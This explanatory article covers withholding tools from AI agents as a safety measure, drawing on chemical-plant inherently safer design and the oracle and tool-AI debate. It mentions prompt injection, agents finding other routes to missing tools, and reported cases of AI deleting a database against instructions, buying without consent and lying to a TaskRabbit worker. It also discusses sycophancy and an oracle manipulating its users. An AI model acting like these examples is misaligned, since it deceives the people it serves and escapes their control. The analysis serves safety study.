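# Withholding tools and actuators from AI agents as a safety strategy, and how open tool ecosystems weaken it

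## What does it mean to withhold a tool from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is a function that reads, computes or changes something outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox, adds up a column of figures or pays an invoice. Apart from the words it shows its user, an agent affects the world only through its tools, so its developer can rule out some kinds of harm by withholding the relevant tools, which means building the agent without them. More commonly, developers supply the tool and add safeguards, such as a monitor that reads the agent's requests or a requirement that a human approve each payment.

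The choice to withhold a tool matters more than it did a few years ago, because agents now do much more than look things up. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated from downloads that the share of use going to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% in sixteen months.

An AI office assistant might be able to read its user's mail and calendar and fetch web pages, but have no tool for sending anything. Someone who wants help with a crowded inbox would find it very useful, but occasionally maddening.

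### How text becomes an action

A language model produces text and nothing else. "The model never runs anything on its own" is the wording in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Separate software does the running, and developers call it the harness: it offers the model its tools, carries out the calls and returns the results. (Usage varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* keeps "harness" for the loop and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Here "harness" covers both.)

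Suppose the user of the office assistant types: tell Maria that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock.

1. The harness sends the model this message together with a list of the available tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in plain language and the inputs the tool expects.
2. The model replies with either an answer or a structured request, which names one tool and fills in its inputs. Here it might name the calendar tool and give Thursday's date.
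3. The harness reads the request, runs the calendar lookup and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until a reply arrives that requests no tool.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one user message can set off hundreds of calls. The model receives only a tool's description and result, never the code behind it. Every interaction with the outside world happens in step 3, in software that a programmer wrote and can inspect.

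The office assistant can write a good note to Maria, but the note stays on the screen until the user copies it into a mail program. Granados (2026) complains in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that when a model has no tools, "you become its hands".

The model could still output a request for a mail-sending tool, but no mail would go out because there would be no tool to carry out the request. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that lets an agent connect to tool servers written by other people. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a call to a tool the server does not offer returns the error "Unknown tool".

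### An absent tool and a forbidden one

The builder could instead give the assistant a sending tool and write in its instructions that it must never use it. The two designs would usually behave the same way, but if the model makes a mistake or someone tries to mislead it, only the assistant with the tool could send something.

An instruction is only text in the prompt. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the harness inserts a message that describes which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command. Codex also has a sandbox that enforces technical restrictions whatever the model outputs, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from external MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A single agent can therefore have some restrictions that are enforced by software and others that depend on the model's compliance.

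AI agents sometimes take actions they were instructed or trained not to take. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recount two cases. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. In the other, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent only for the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without the user's consent, although OpenAI had specifically trained it to ask first. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that instructing or training an agent not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it.

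Deliberate deception widens the gap. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An office assistant reads mail from strangers, so anyone who knows its user's address can put text in front of the model. A rule against sending mail works only if the model follows it despite every such attempt, while withholding the sending tool works however the model interprets the text. Stein makes the general point that an agent can act on malicious instructions only when it has tools to act with.

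*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji 2026) formally models a harness as a set of modules, each of which contributes some actions and the laws that govern them. A builder can attach a condition that blocks an action, or unload the module, which removes the action along with its laws. A blocked action becomes available again as soon as the blocking condition stops holding, whereas an unloaded one stays unavailable until somebody loads its module. But in Ji's system, loading a module is itself an action. If the agent can perform that action, it needs only one more step to use a missing tool than a forbidden one, so the builder gains little by unloading the module.

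Withholding a tool also doesn't determine what an agent will do next, since it may look for another way to finish its task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks that the available tools cannot accomplish. The correct response is to acknowledge what is missing and stop. An agent fails if it finishes the job by a workaround or reports success without mentioning what was missing.

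### Kinds of tools

The number of other routes depends on what the remaining tools can do. Stein sorts tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained setting, from general-purpose tools, which can do the work of many narrow ones. The examples below come from the study's catalogue.

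| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

The office assistant's mail and calendar tools are narrow perception tools. Its web fetcher is a perception tool too, but a general-purpose one.

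An actuator is a tool or device that changes the world, whether by sending a payment, deleting a file or opening a valve. The word comes from robotics, and older policy writing used it mainly for hardware. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) suggested that lawmakers might single out systems able to use "effectors" to manipulate the physical environment, because only embodied systems can directly injure people or damage property. That distinction is harder to defend now, because an agent with a login to a plant's control system can open a valve without having a body, and an agent can transfer money without moving anything physical.

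An agent's action space is everything it can do with its tools, alone and in combination. The number of tools is a poor measure of it. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies the Google password, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies access tokens. Removing the Drive tool while leaving the other routes open makes access less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

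*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) roughly measured this for one agent. It considered ten classes of effects that the agent's tools could produce, such as writing files or using the network. For each class, it checked whether the agent could still produce the effect if the builder deleted every tool named for it but kept the command line. The agent could do so for five of the ten. Deleting only the command line did even less, since other tools could still produce nine of the ten. The agent classified the effects itself from the tools' descriptions, so the exact counts deserve little weight. Still, the pattern is what one would expect of general-purpose tools, and it means that a builder has to withhold effects, which takes more work than deleting tools by name.

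### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer a vocabulary for deciding what to withhold. They focus on the circumstances that people around a model can arrange, rather than on what the model is capable of or inclined to do, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control or at what level.

The deployment context combines a use and a setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share a setting, but only the targeting system is in what the framework calls a high-stakes context. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the machinery for sending mail. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that affordances determine which of its capabilities a system has the opportunity to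 express. Permissions set how far a system may use an affordance. An agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read it. Another agent might have permission to post but no connection to the site, so the permission would have no effect.

Withholding a tool removes an affordance, while most safeguards adjust permissions. The distinction can blur in practice. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's credentials cover, so narrowing those credentials can remove a tool from the agent's list. The server's owner would call this a permission change, but for the agent it works like withholding the tool.

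Under the framework, whoever grants an affordance first checks whether the intended use needs it, and by default withholds it if not. They also consider what undesirable behaviour the affordance would unlock given the system's abilities, whether permissions can narrow it, and whether the system could manipulate its users into granting more. The guidance on permissions follows least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

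The report applies these questions to an assistant that manages an inbox and answers mail. The proposed design has internet access, access to the user's files, a readable calendar and permission to delete messages. The report removes internet access, because the user can supply any facts a reply needs, and deletion, because archiving also tidies an inbox and can be undone. It limits file access to one folder that only the user can fill, or removes it and has the user attach files by hand. The calendar shows only when the user is busy or free. The assistant can still send mail, possibly with the user's approval for each message, because answering mail is the product's purpose.

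That assistant can send email but can't browse the web, while the office assistant described earlier can browse the web but can't send email. Both designs pass the necessity test for their different jobs, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how broadly the job is described. The worked example also omits prompt injection, which is a major gap for software that reads email from strangers.

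*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also distinguishes an agent's agency from its autonomy. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may run unattended all day and so have high autonomy. Another agent may have dozens of tools but consult its user at every turn, which gives it high agency and low autonomy. Withholding a tool reduces an agent's agency, while requiring approval for its actions reduces its autonomy and takes up a person's attention each time.

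### What a builder can leave out

Tools are the obvious thing to withhold, but several other parts of a system will do.

- Action tools, such as those that send messages or move money. The office assistant lacks all of these.
- Write access. An agent may be able to open a folder or a database without being able to alter it.
- Network access. An agent that works on local files may need no connection to anything else.
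- Credentials. A browser without the user's password reaches only what any visitor can see, so the same tool can be nearly harmless or very powerful depending on what the user has typed into it.
- Physical devices, from drones to door locks and valves.
- The ability to install further tools, or to write them. Every other item on the list depends on this one, for the reason that Ji's model brings out.

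The last item needs particular care because tool lists can change. Model Context Protocol lets a server change the tools it offers and notify the agent's software when it does. Under the protocol, that software should also distrust a description of a tool's behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. In the session that *Reachability, Not Observation* examined, the initial list showed only 30% of the tools the agent could eventually call, so a builder who checked only that list would have missed most of them.

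### Two claims

The case for withholding a tool rests on the claim that this is more dependable than supervising its use. A monitor or an approval step has to work every time because the hazard is still there, while a missing tool requires no vigilance. The way tool calls work supports this claim but doesn't prove it. An agent can use general-purpose tools to produce the same effect another way, and supervision might catch most of the harm while sacrificing far less usefulness.

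The other claim is that a missing tool does not stay missing in an open market for tools. The connector that links Claude to Gmail is a close counterpart to the office assistant. Anthropic's documentation at one point described it as read-only, unable to "create, send, or modify emails". Composio's *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*, a sales pitch from a company that supplies such connections, describes a version that could save drafts but still not send them. It questions the point of that and offers a replacement with more than 61 tools. The list in Anthropic's *Gmail* now includes tools to send, reply and forward, and Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* presents sending as an ordinary feature. According to TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, the company told users, "You control when it needs your approval", and many replied that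 they worried about mail going out unseen. For related actions in Google Drive, such as sharing files or moving them to the trash, Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude asks for approval by default, and that on business plans the account's owners decide whether members may turn this off. Sending email through the Gmail connector was once impossible and now depends on a permission setting that somebody has to get right.

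## What does inherently safer design in chemical plants teach?

The claim that withholding a tool is more dependable than supervising its use has a precedent in chemical engineering, where people have argued for half a century about whether to remove hazards or guard against them. The argument took its modern form after the explosion at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974.

The Flixborough works made an ingredient of nylon by passing cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through a row of six large reactors. The liquid was under pressure and at 155°C, so any that escaped would boil at once. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, retells the accident from the official Court of Inquiry's findings. About two months before the explosion, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a pipe, which they built on site without drawings or calculations and propped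 on scaffolding. When they restarted the plant after a later repair, the pipe buckled. Tons of boiling cyclohexane escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 28 people, including all 18 in the control-room building.

The Court of Inquiry blamed the pipe, but Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in why one broken pipe could do so much damage. According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, he concluded that the plant had to hold a huge stock of cyclohexane because the process was very inefficient. A plant that converted more of the liquid could hold less of it, so the same break would release less. Kletz made the general case in a lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which most people date to 1978 because he delivered it in December 1977 but it was printed in May 1978.

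Later that year, in ICI's staff newsletter *Is There a Simpler Solution?*, Kletz described the habit that the lecture attacked, in which engineers design a plant, look for its hazards and then add equipment to control them. One example is an electrical control unit that gave off sparks and stood where flammable vapour might collect. Engineers kept the unit flushed with nitrogen and fitted a trip to cut the power if the nitrogen pressure fell. The nitrogen became contaminated and the pressure dropped, but the trip had been disarmed, and the unit exploded. The unit would have needed neither the nitrogen nor the trip if it had stood a few metres away, in a safe area.

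It is hard to say how many lives inherently safer design has saved. Flavell-While reports that ICI's rate of fatal accidents fell from 7 to 2.5 per hundred million working hours between 1968 and 1982, when Kletz was its safety adviser. But Kletz did much else in those years, and according to the same newsletter, ICI spent more than many other companies on gas detectors, emergency valves and trips, and recovered the money by having fewer serious fires. The fall in deaths therefore can't show that removing hazards works better than guarding against them. Particular accidents provide better evidence, because one can see what a smaller stock of chemicals or a different location would have changed.

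### Four strategies and four tiers

Engineers now usually divide inherently safer design into four strategies. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives examples of each from chemical plants.

- **Minimise** means keeping less of the hazardous material or energy. A European company used to store many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that consumed it. It built a unit that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight into the second process, with no storage in between.
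- **Substitute** means using something less hazardous. Makers of acrylate esters once used a process that involved acetylene, carbon monoxide and nickel carbonyl. Most now start from propylene, which is still flammable but far less troublesome.
- **Moderate** means using the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water, which cut the distance that a hazardous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to ten.
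- **Simplify** means taking out complexity that invites mistakes. A new process for methyl acetate replaced ten major pieces of equipment with three, and did away with many of the pipes, flanges and instruments that had served them.

All four are inherent measures, which rank above passive, active and procedural ones. An inherent measure removes a hazard or shrinks it until its consequences are tolerable. A passive measure leaves the hazard in place but contains it without sensors or moving parts. For example, a vessel built for 200 pounds per square inch will hold a runaway reaction that can reach at most 120. An active measure must detect a problem and respond, like the switch in a storage tank that shuts the feed valve before the tank overflows. Procedural measures depend on people, such as an operator trained to stop the feeds and cool the reactor if it passes 75°C.

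Each step down this ranking adds something that has to work. The vessel wall only has to be there. The switch has to sense the level, and the valve has to close. The operator has to be watching, remember the training and act in time. Hendershot says the order of dependability holds "usually (but not always)" and that most real systems need several tiers at once.

Guards do sometimes work. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd describe a runaway reaction that burst a vessel at a West Virginia insecticide plant in 2008 and killed two people. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical behind the 1984 Bhopal disaster, stood nearby. The plant had considered an explosion close to the tank in its risk assessment, so the tank had a debris shield and water cannons, which kept the accident from spreading to it.

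The boundaries between the categories are loose. Murphy and Ackroyd class that shield as moderation, though it looks passive by Hendershot's definitions. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023), a magazine article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), likewise classes dikes as moderation. Kletz's own early list did not include "simplify". A measure's label therefore matters less than what has to go right for the measure to work.

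### The same categories for an AI agent

The table gives a counterpart for each category in an agent such as the office assistant, along with the condition on which it depends.

| Category | Agent version | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | No tool for deleting files | No other tool can delete them |
| Substitute | A tool that drafts mail replaces one that sends it | The user reads the draft before sending |
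| Moderate | A cap on spending | The cap holds whatever the model outputs |
| Simplify | A few tools, each built for a whole task | None of them is a general-purpose tool |
| Passive | A sandbox that limits which files and connections the agent can reach | Somebody configured it correctly |
| Active | A monitor that blocks suspicious calls | It recognises the danger in time |
| Procedural | A written instruction not to delete files | The model follows it |

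The spending cap is hard to classify because it can be enforced in different ways. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, lists spending caps among the guardrails that operate while an agent runs. If software adds up the payments and blocks the one that would exceed the limit, the cap works like the switch in the storage tank, and a bug in the addition defeats it. A prepaid card with $200 on it is closer to a smaller tank, because the card holds no more money to lose. A product's settings page might describe both as a $200 limit.

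On balance, a sandbox seems better described as passive than active. It doesn't quite meet Hendershot's standard for passive devices, which "function simply because they exist", since software has to check each request and block some of them. But it doesn't have to recognise danger, because it blocks every write outside the permitted folder, harmless or not. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) puts sandboxes in a "structural" class, together with network isolation and resource quotas, because such mechanisms hold regardless of how the model behaves. Unlike a steel vessel, however, a sandbox can be weakened by editing a line of configuration.

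Builders may also treat a sandbox as a reason to remove other safeguards. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that because its sandbox limits the damage, OpenAI's Codex can offer a mode that works without asking for approval. That may be sensible, but the sandbox then replaces the approval step instead of adding to it.

Simplifying has a counterpart at laboratories where agents run scientific instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent high-level tools that carry out whole routines, and keeping the many low-level commands inside those tools. Agents behave less predictably and perform worse when they have many low-level commands to choose from. The tools also need their own guardrails so that a mistaken call can't damage an instrument. Even a short list of tools is not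 enough if it includes a command line.

The written instruction fits its tier worst. A plant procedure is written for an operator who stands between the hazard and the harm and would rather not be hurt, whereas a prompt instruction is written for the model, which is the source of the hazardous request. A human who approves each action is a closer match for the trained operator.

### An example with numbers

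Some arithmetic shows what removal buys. The numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 tasks a year and attempts a harmful deletion in one task out of every 1,000, which makes ten attempts. A person reviews each deletion and stops 95% of the harmful ones. The number that get through each year is

10,000 × 1/1,000 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5

or one every two years. Without a delete tool, that route gives no deletions at all. The difference grows with use: at a million tasks a year, the same approval step would let 50 harmful deletions through, even if the reviewer stayed just as alert, while the missing tool would still give none.

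The comparison must also include other ways of deleting the file. Suppose the assistant also has a command line that nobody reviews, and that in 5% of the ten cases it finds no delete tool and uses the command line instead. The result is again 0.5 deletions a year, the same as with the supervised tool. In this example, removing the tool is safer only if the share is below 5% or the builder also blocks the command line. If the share is higher, removal leads to more deletions than supervision. This assumes that an assistant with a supervised delete tool never tries the command line. If it also does so when a reviewer refuses a deletion, the supervised design leads to more than 0.5 deletions a year too.

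The 95% figure is doubtful too. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, each assumed to be low, and then ignore the resulting risk because it is so small. The ten attempts may not be independent. One deceptive email could prompt the same deletion in a hundred mailboxes, and a reviewer who falls for it once may fall for it every time. The figure of zero for the missing tool depends on the claim that no other tool can delete files, rather than on an estimate of human alertness, and an engineer can check that claim before anyone uses the assistant.

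### Hazards that move

Chemical engineers call a design inherently "safer" only with respect to a particular hazard. Hendershot insists on this, and says that designers have to evaluate the design separately for each of the other hazards. For example, water-based paint is less flammable than solvent-based paint and its solvent is less toxic, but microbes can grow in it because of that low toxicity, so the manufacturer has to add a biocide.

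Early refrigeration systems used ammonia, light hydrocarbons or sulphur dioxide, which were variously toxic, flammable and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons to avoid those hazards, but decades later had to phase them out because they damaged the environment. Some home refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, in amounts as small as 120 grams. A small amount of the original hazard turned out to be better than a supposedly harmless replacement. For an agent, the equivalent might be a delete tool that works only in one scratch folder.

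A safer design can also move a hazard to somebody else. According to AIChE's article, when a water-treatment works replaces chlorine gas with bleach, the factory that makes the bleach may need more chlorine, so the change may only shift the risk to another site. Replacing a send tool with a draft tool could shift risk in a similar way, because it makes the user the last check, and a tired user may send twenty drafts without reading them. An assistant that can't delete anything may also keep confidential files long after their owner should have deleted them.

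For this reason, AIChE's *Inherently Safer Principles* (2026), a bulletin for plant workers, tells them to put even a change that removes a hazard through the plant's normal change review. An agent's builder could similarly ask, before removing a tool, what people and the agent will do instead.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The best plant examples remove the hazard and keep the product, and Kletz did not tell the industry to stop making nylon. Some also save money. Hendershot describes a chlorination process that moved to a reactor a third of the size, which cut batch time by 75% and halved chlorine consumption. So the first step is to look for another way to do the same job, such as the archiving that replaced deletion in Apollo Research's inbox assistant. But not every tool has such a good replacement, and that assistant still had to send mail.

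The analogy is weakest after the removal, because an agent, unlike cyclohexane, may look for another route. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, observe that as systems become more autonomous, incomplete instructions or boundaries can lead them to find routes and use tools in ways that people neither anticipated nor authorised. A developer can also replace the model inside an agent overnight, and the new model may find a route that the old one missed, whereas the properties of cyclohexane do not change. An engineer who has removed a tank does not need to check it again, but whoever removes a tool has to recheck the remaining tools, both then and after each new model.

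Removal also lasts longer in a plant than in an AI agent. A company that has taken out a large storage tank would have to buy and install another to get it back. The difficulty of changing equipment also makes hazards harder to remove during design. Kletz complained that designers often discover a hazard only after they have ordered the vessels, when it is too late to do anything but add protection. A builder can remove a tool from an agent late in a project with almost no effort, but anybody with access to the settings can restore it just as easily. Some changes to plants are quick too, such as the Flixborough pipe, which was added to a plant that the Court of Inquiry considered well designed.

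Hendershot defines a hazard as an inherent characteristic of a material or of the conditions of its use. Chlorine, for example, is toxic in any plant. But a tool that reads files may be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another that can also send mail, because the hazard comes from the combination of tools.

Hendershot analyzed a similar case from chemistry. At a plant that made methyl isothiocyanate, operators had for more than twenty years left a heated pipe full of waste liquid after each transfer. One weekend the pipe burst, in a building that was luckily empty. Laboratory tests revealed a decomposition reaction that nobody had known about. The burst required three simultaneous conditions, which were enough water in the waste, a faulty controller that overheated the pipe, and closed valves at both ends.

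The company's response is probably more useful to an agent's builder than the simpler examples. It removed water from every vessel where that was feasible, because the reaction couldn't happen without it. Where heat or water might still get in, it added interlocks, bigger relief valves and blankets of dry nitrogen, and it told operators to empty heated pipes after each transfer. It also looked for the same chemistry elsewhere in the plant, and most of the changes were far from the pipe that burst. Removing one necessary ingredient from a dangerous combination can be enough, provided that someone has identified the combination.

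### Safety engineers on AI

Researchers have applied these ideas to AI for about a decade, though not to tools at first. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) defined inherently safe design as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by building an airship without hydrogen. The paper was about systems that make predictions, for instance about loan applicants or patients, so the hazards to exclude were inside the model. Varshney proposed using interpretable models and leaving out any input that has no causal connection with the outcome.

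*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses. One could say the same of an agent that describes its plan before acting. The description may help a reviewer, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do next.

The engineer Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that would lead to an accident under the worst conditions in its surroundings (described in Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*). This definition suits agents better than the chemical one. If an assistant can read confidential files and also write to strangers, that is a hazard even if both tools work perfectly, and a designer can rule it out directly. Leveson also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for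 safety, which is a reason not to treat a well-behaved model as a safe system.

Others have begun to apply safety engineering to newer worries about AI. In December 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a partnership between the University of York and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, published a white paper on the growing interest in guardrails for AI models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's methods to trace how people might lose control of an AI system. It covers only a simple arrangement in normal operation, and leaves for later systems that have several agents, modify themselves or lack a single controller. A list of withheld tools would also be hardest to keep accurate for these systems.

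Kroll and colleagues come closest to Kletz's view. They write that designing a system without a hazard is better than controlling the hazard, and that AI research pays too little attention to such design. In their view, most of the field's effort goes into making components more reliable or adding new ones, such as filters and guard models, although components that each work correctly can still cause a disaster together. But they are also wary of treating any technical measure as having solved safety, which would include removing a tool. They put more weight on whether an organisation's schedules leave room for caution and whether anyone in it has the standing to refuse.

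The Flixborough accident supports this point. Turney notes that the works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left some time before the accident. None of the remaining senior staff recognised that the pipe posed an engineering problem, and the people at the meeting that approved it treated the job as routine plumbing.

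## Would an AI that can only answer questions be safe?

The strictest form of this strategy is to withhold every tool. Without its mail, calendar and web tools, the office assistant could still answer questions, but nothing would happen until somebody acted on the answers. Researchers debated this design long before anyone could build a useful version, mostly with machines far more intelligent than people in mind. Chemical engineering is little help here, because a tank of cyclohexane can't persuade an operator to open a valve, as an AI might.

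### Oracles and tools

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to pursue goals that might be flawed, and that nobody had a general solution. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and they criticised the available methods of controlling it.

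Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful about a different design, which he called "tool AI". In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, which worked on AI risk. One of his complaints was that it had ignored tool AI. Such a system would work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

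Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the best alternatives. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the execution out. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent tool would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and he expected advanced AI to take this form by default because nearly all software already did.

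The oracle proposal assumes a machine with goals of its own that people try to contain, whereas Karnofsky's tool proposal assumes a machine with no goals, and so no reason to trick anybody. The tool may still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary bug.

Language models meet Karnofsky's condition surprisingly well, because a model's request to use a tool is only text until the harness carries it out. But the proposal also allowed the tool to collect data through a few safe, preset actions, and allowed people to drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that they weren't needed. These allowances are sensible engineering, but they could also gradually turn a tool into an agent.

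### The reader as actuator

People usually ask for advice because they intend to act on it. Suppose the owner of a small company asks a chatbot how to free up space on a server, then runs the suggested command without understanding it. If the command deletes the customer records, the loss is the same as if an AI agent had run it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern uses Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against his argument. Google Maps controls no traffic lights and drives no cars, but so many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic. By sending each driver along the route that looks fastest for them, it can make an area slower for everyone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts human operators among the means by which an AI confined to an isolated computer could affect the world. It adds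 that an internet connection would considerably widen such an AI's influence, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

An AI that can act only through people is still restricted, because people work more slowly than software, stop to rest and sometimes object. An agent with tools can repeat a faulty plan in a thousand accounts within hours, while a chatbot with the same plan needs a thousand people to go along with it.

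AI systems have gotten people to act for them in a few documented cases. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outside testers asked it to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had guided the model and operated the web browser for it, although *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, presents this as a plan the model thought up.

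In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude could email a partner firm to ask for physical work, and the firm's staff restocked the shelves. Since early 2026 agents have also been able to hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website that connects to agents over the Model Context Protocol. In its first weeks, many more people offered to work than agents offered jobs.

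These cases show that people will follow a machine's instructions if it pays them, if it deceives them, or if doing so is part of their job. Withholding control of a robot arm or a door lock from an agent that can send messages and money therefore achieves less than it seems to. The cases are weaker evidence about oracles, because an AI that can only answer its own user can't contact a stranger on TaskRabbit, and none of the cases involved an AI recruiting the person who was questioning it.

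### Persuasion and trust

An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, would have to use its answers to recruit someone to act for it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this idea by playing a captive AI in typed conversations, and twice persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. He never published the transcripts, and a human playing an AI is weak evidence of what a real one could do.

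The way developers train chatbots is a better reason for concern. Karnofsky's tool has no reason to mislead because nothing in its program rewards it for its effect on the user, but many language models don't fit that description. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that when developers train a model on human ratings, they reward its answers for their effect on the raters. One result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. This can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs. A model that has learned to write what people like to read selects its words partly for their influence, even if it has no plan to escape.

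Rewarding an oracle for accuracy instead of approval can also create bad incentives, because the oracle might score better by steering users towards easy questions or by making the world more predictable. Gwern takes both possibilities from Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the oracle paper. Both require an AI that considers the effects of its answers, which is a demanding assumption, though less so for a system capable enough to be worth asking about everything.

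An honest answer can also be too complicated to check. A chess program can recommend a pawn move after analyzing billions of positions, far too many to include in a summary a person could read. A program that proposes a new drug or an economic policy also has to leave things out. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the oracle paper, has warned that the summary may omit the very drawback that matters to people, or make the suggestion sound as attractive as possible.

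If the answers keep turning out well, people check them less. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which humans play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mainly picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, the computers were so good that human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and letting humans overrule the computers made the play worse. The same could happen with other kinds of advice, and a person who has learned that overruling the machine is usually a mistake will probably not overrule it when it is wrong.

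The AI may also advise people to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers what happens when someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. If the user of the office assistant asked how to spend less time on email, an honest answer might well be to give the assistant a tool for sending it.

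### Gwern's two arguments

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people would not stick with a tool AI even if it were safe. Gwern makes an economic claim and a technical one, which have different consequences for anyone who wants to withhold tools.

The economic claim is that customers want the job done. They would rather be at their destination than have good directions, and rather make money than receive a stock tip that is valid for a few microseconds. The person in the loop also limits how much a faster AI can help. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, and the software becomes *k* times faster at the rest, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

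1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If the person accounts for half the time and the software becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times faster. Even infinitely fast software could only double its speed. So the better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person, even if the resulting system is worse in other ways. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but expects the pressure to persist.

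The technical claim is that an AI that can choose actions will also give better answers. One argument for it is nearly a matter of definition. An agent can always just answer, so it has every option that a tool has and more, though it has to learn when acting won't help. The rest of the argument comes from machine learning, where a system does better when it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from and what experiment to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then played against itself, tried moves that no human had tried, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

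But most of these actions don't need an actuator. A program that decides to think for longer affects nothing outside the computer, and AlphaGo's self-play changed only a simulated board. Gwern lists acting on the outside world last, after choices about computation, training, data and design. The technical claim is therefore a strong argument against building AI from passive predictors, but a much weaker one against denying a finished system the means to send mail or move money. Searching the web and running code are the difficult cases in between, because they improve answers but are also general-purpose tools.

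### What happened after 2022

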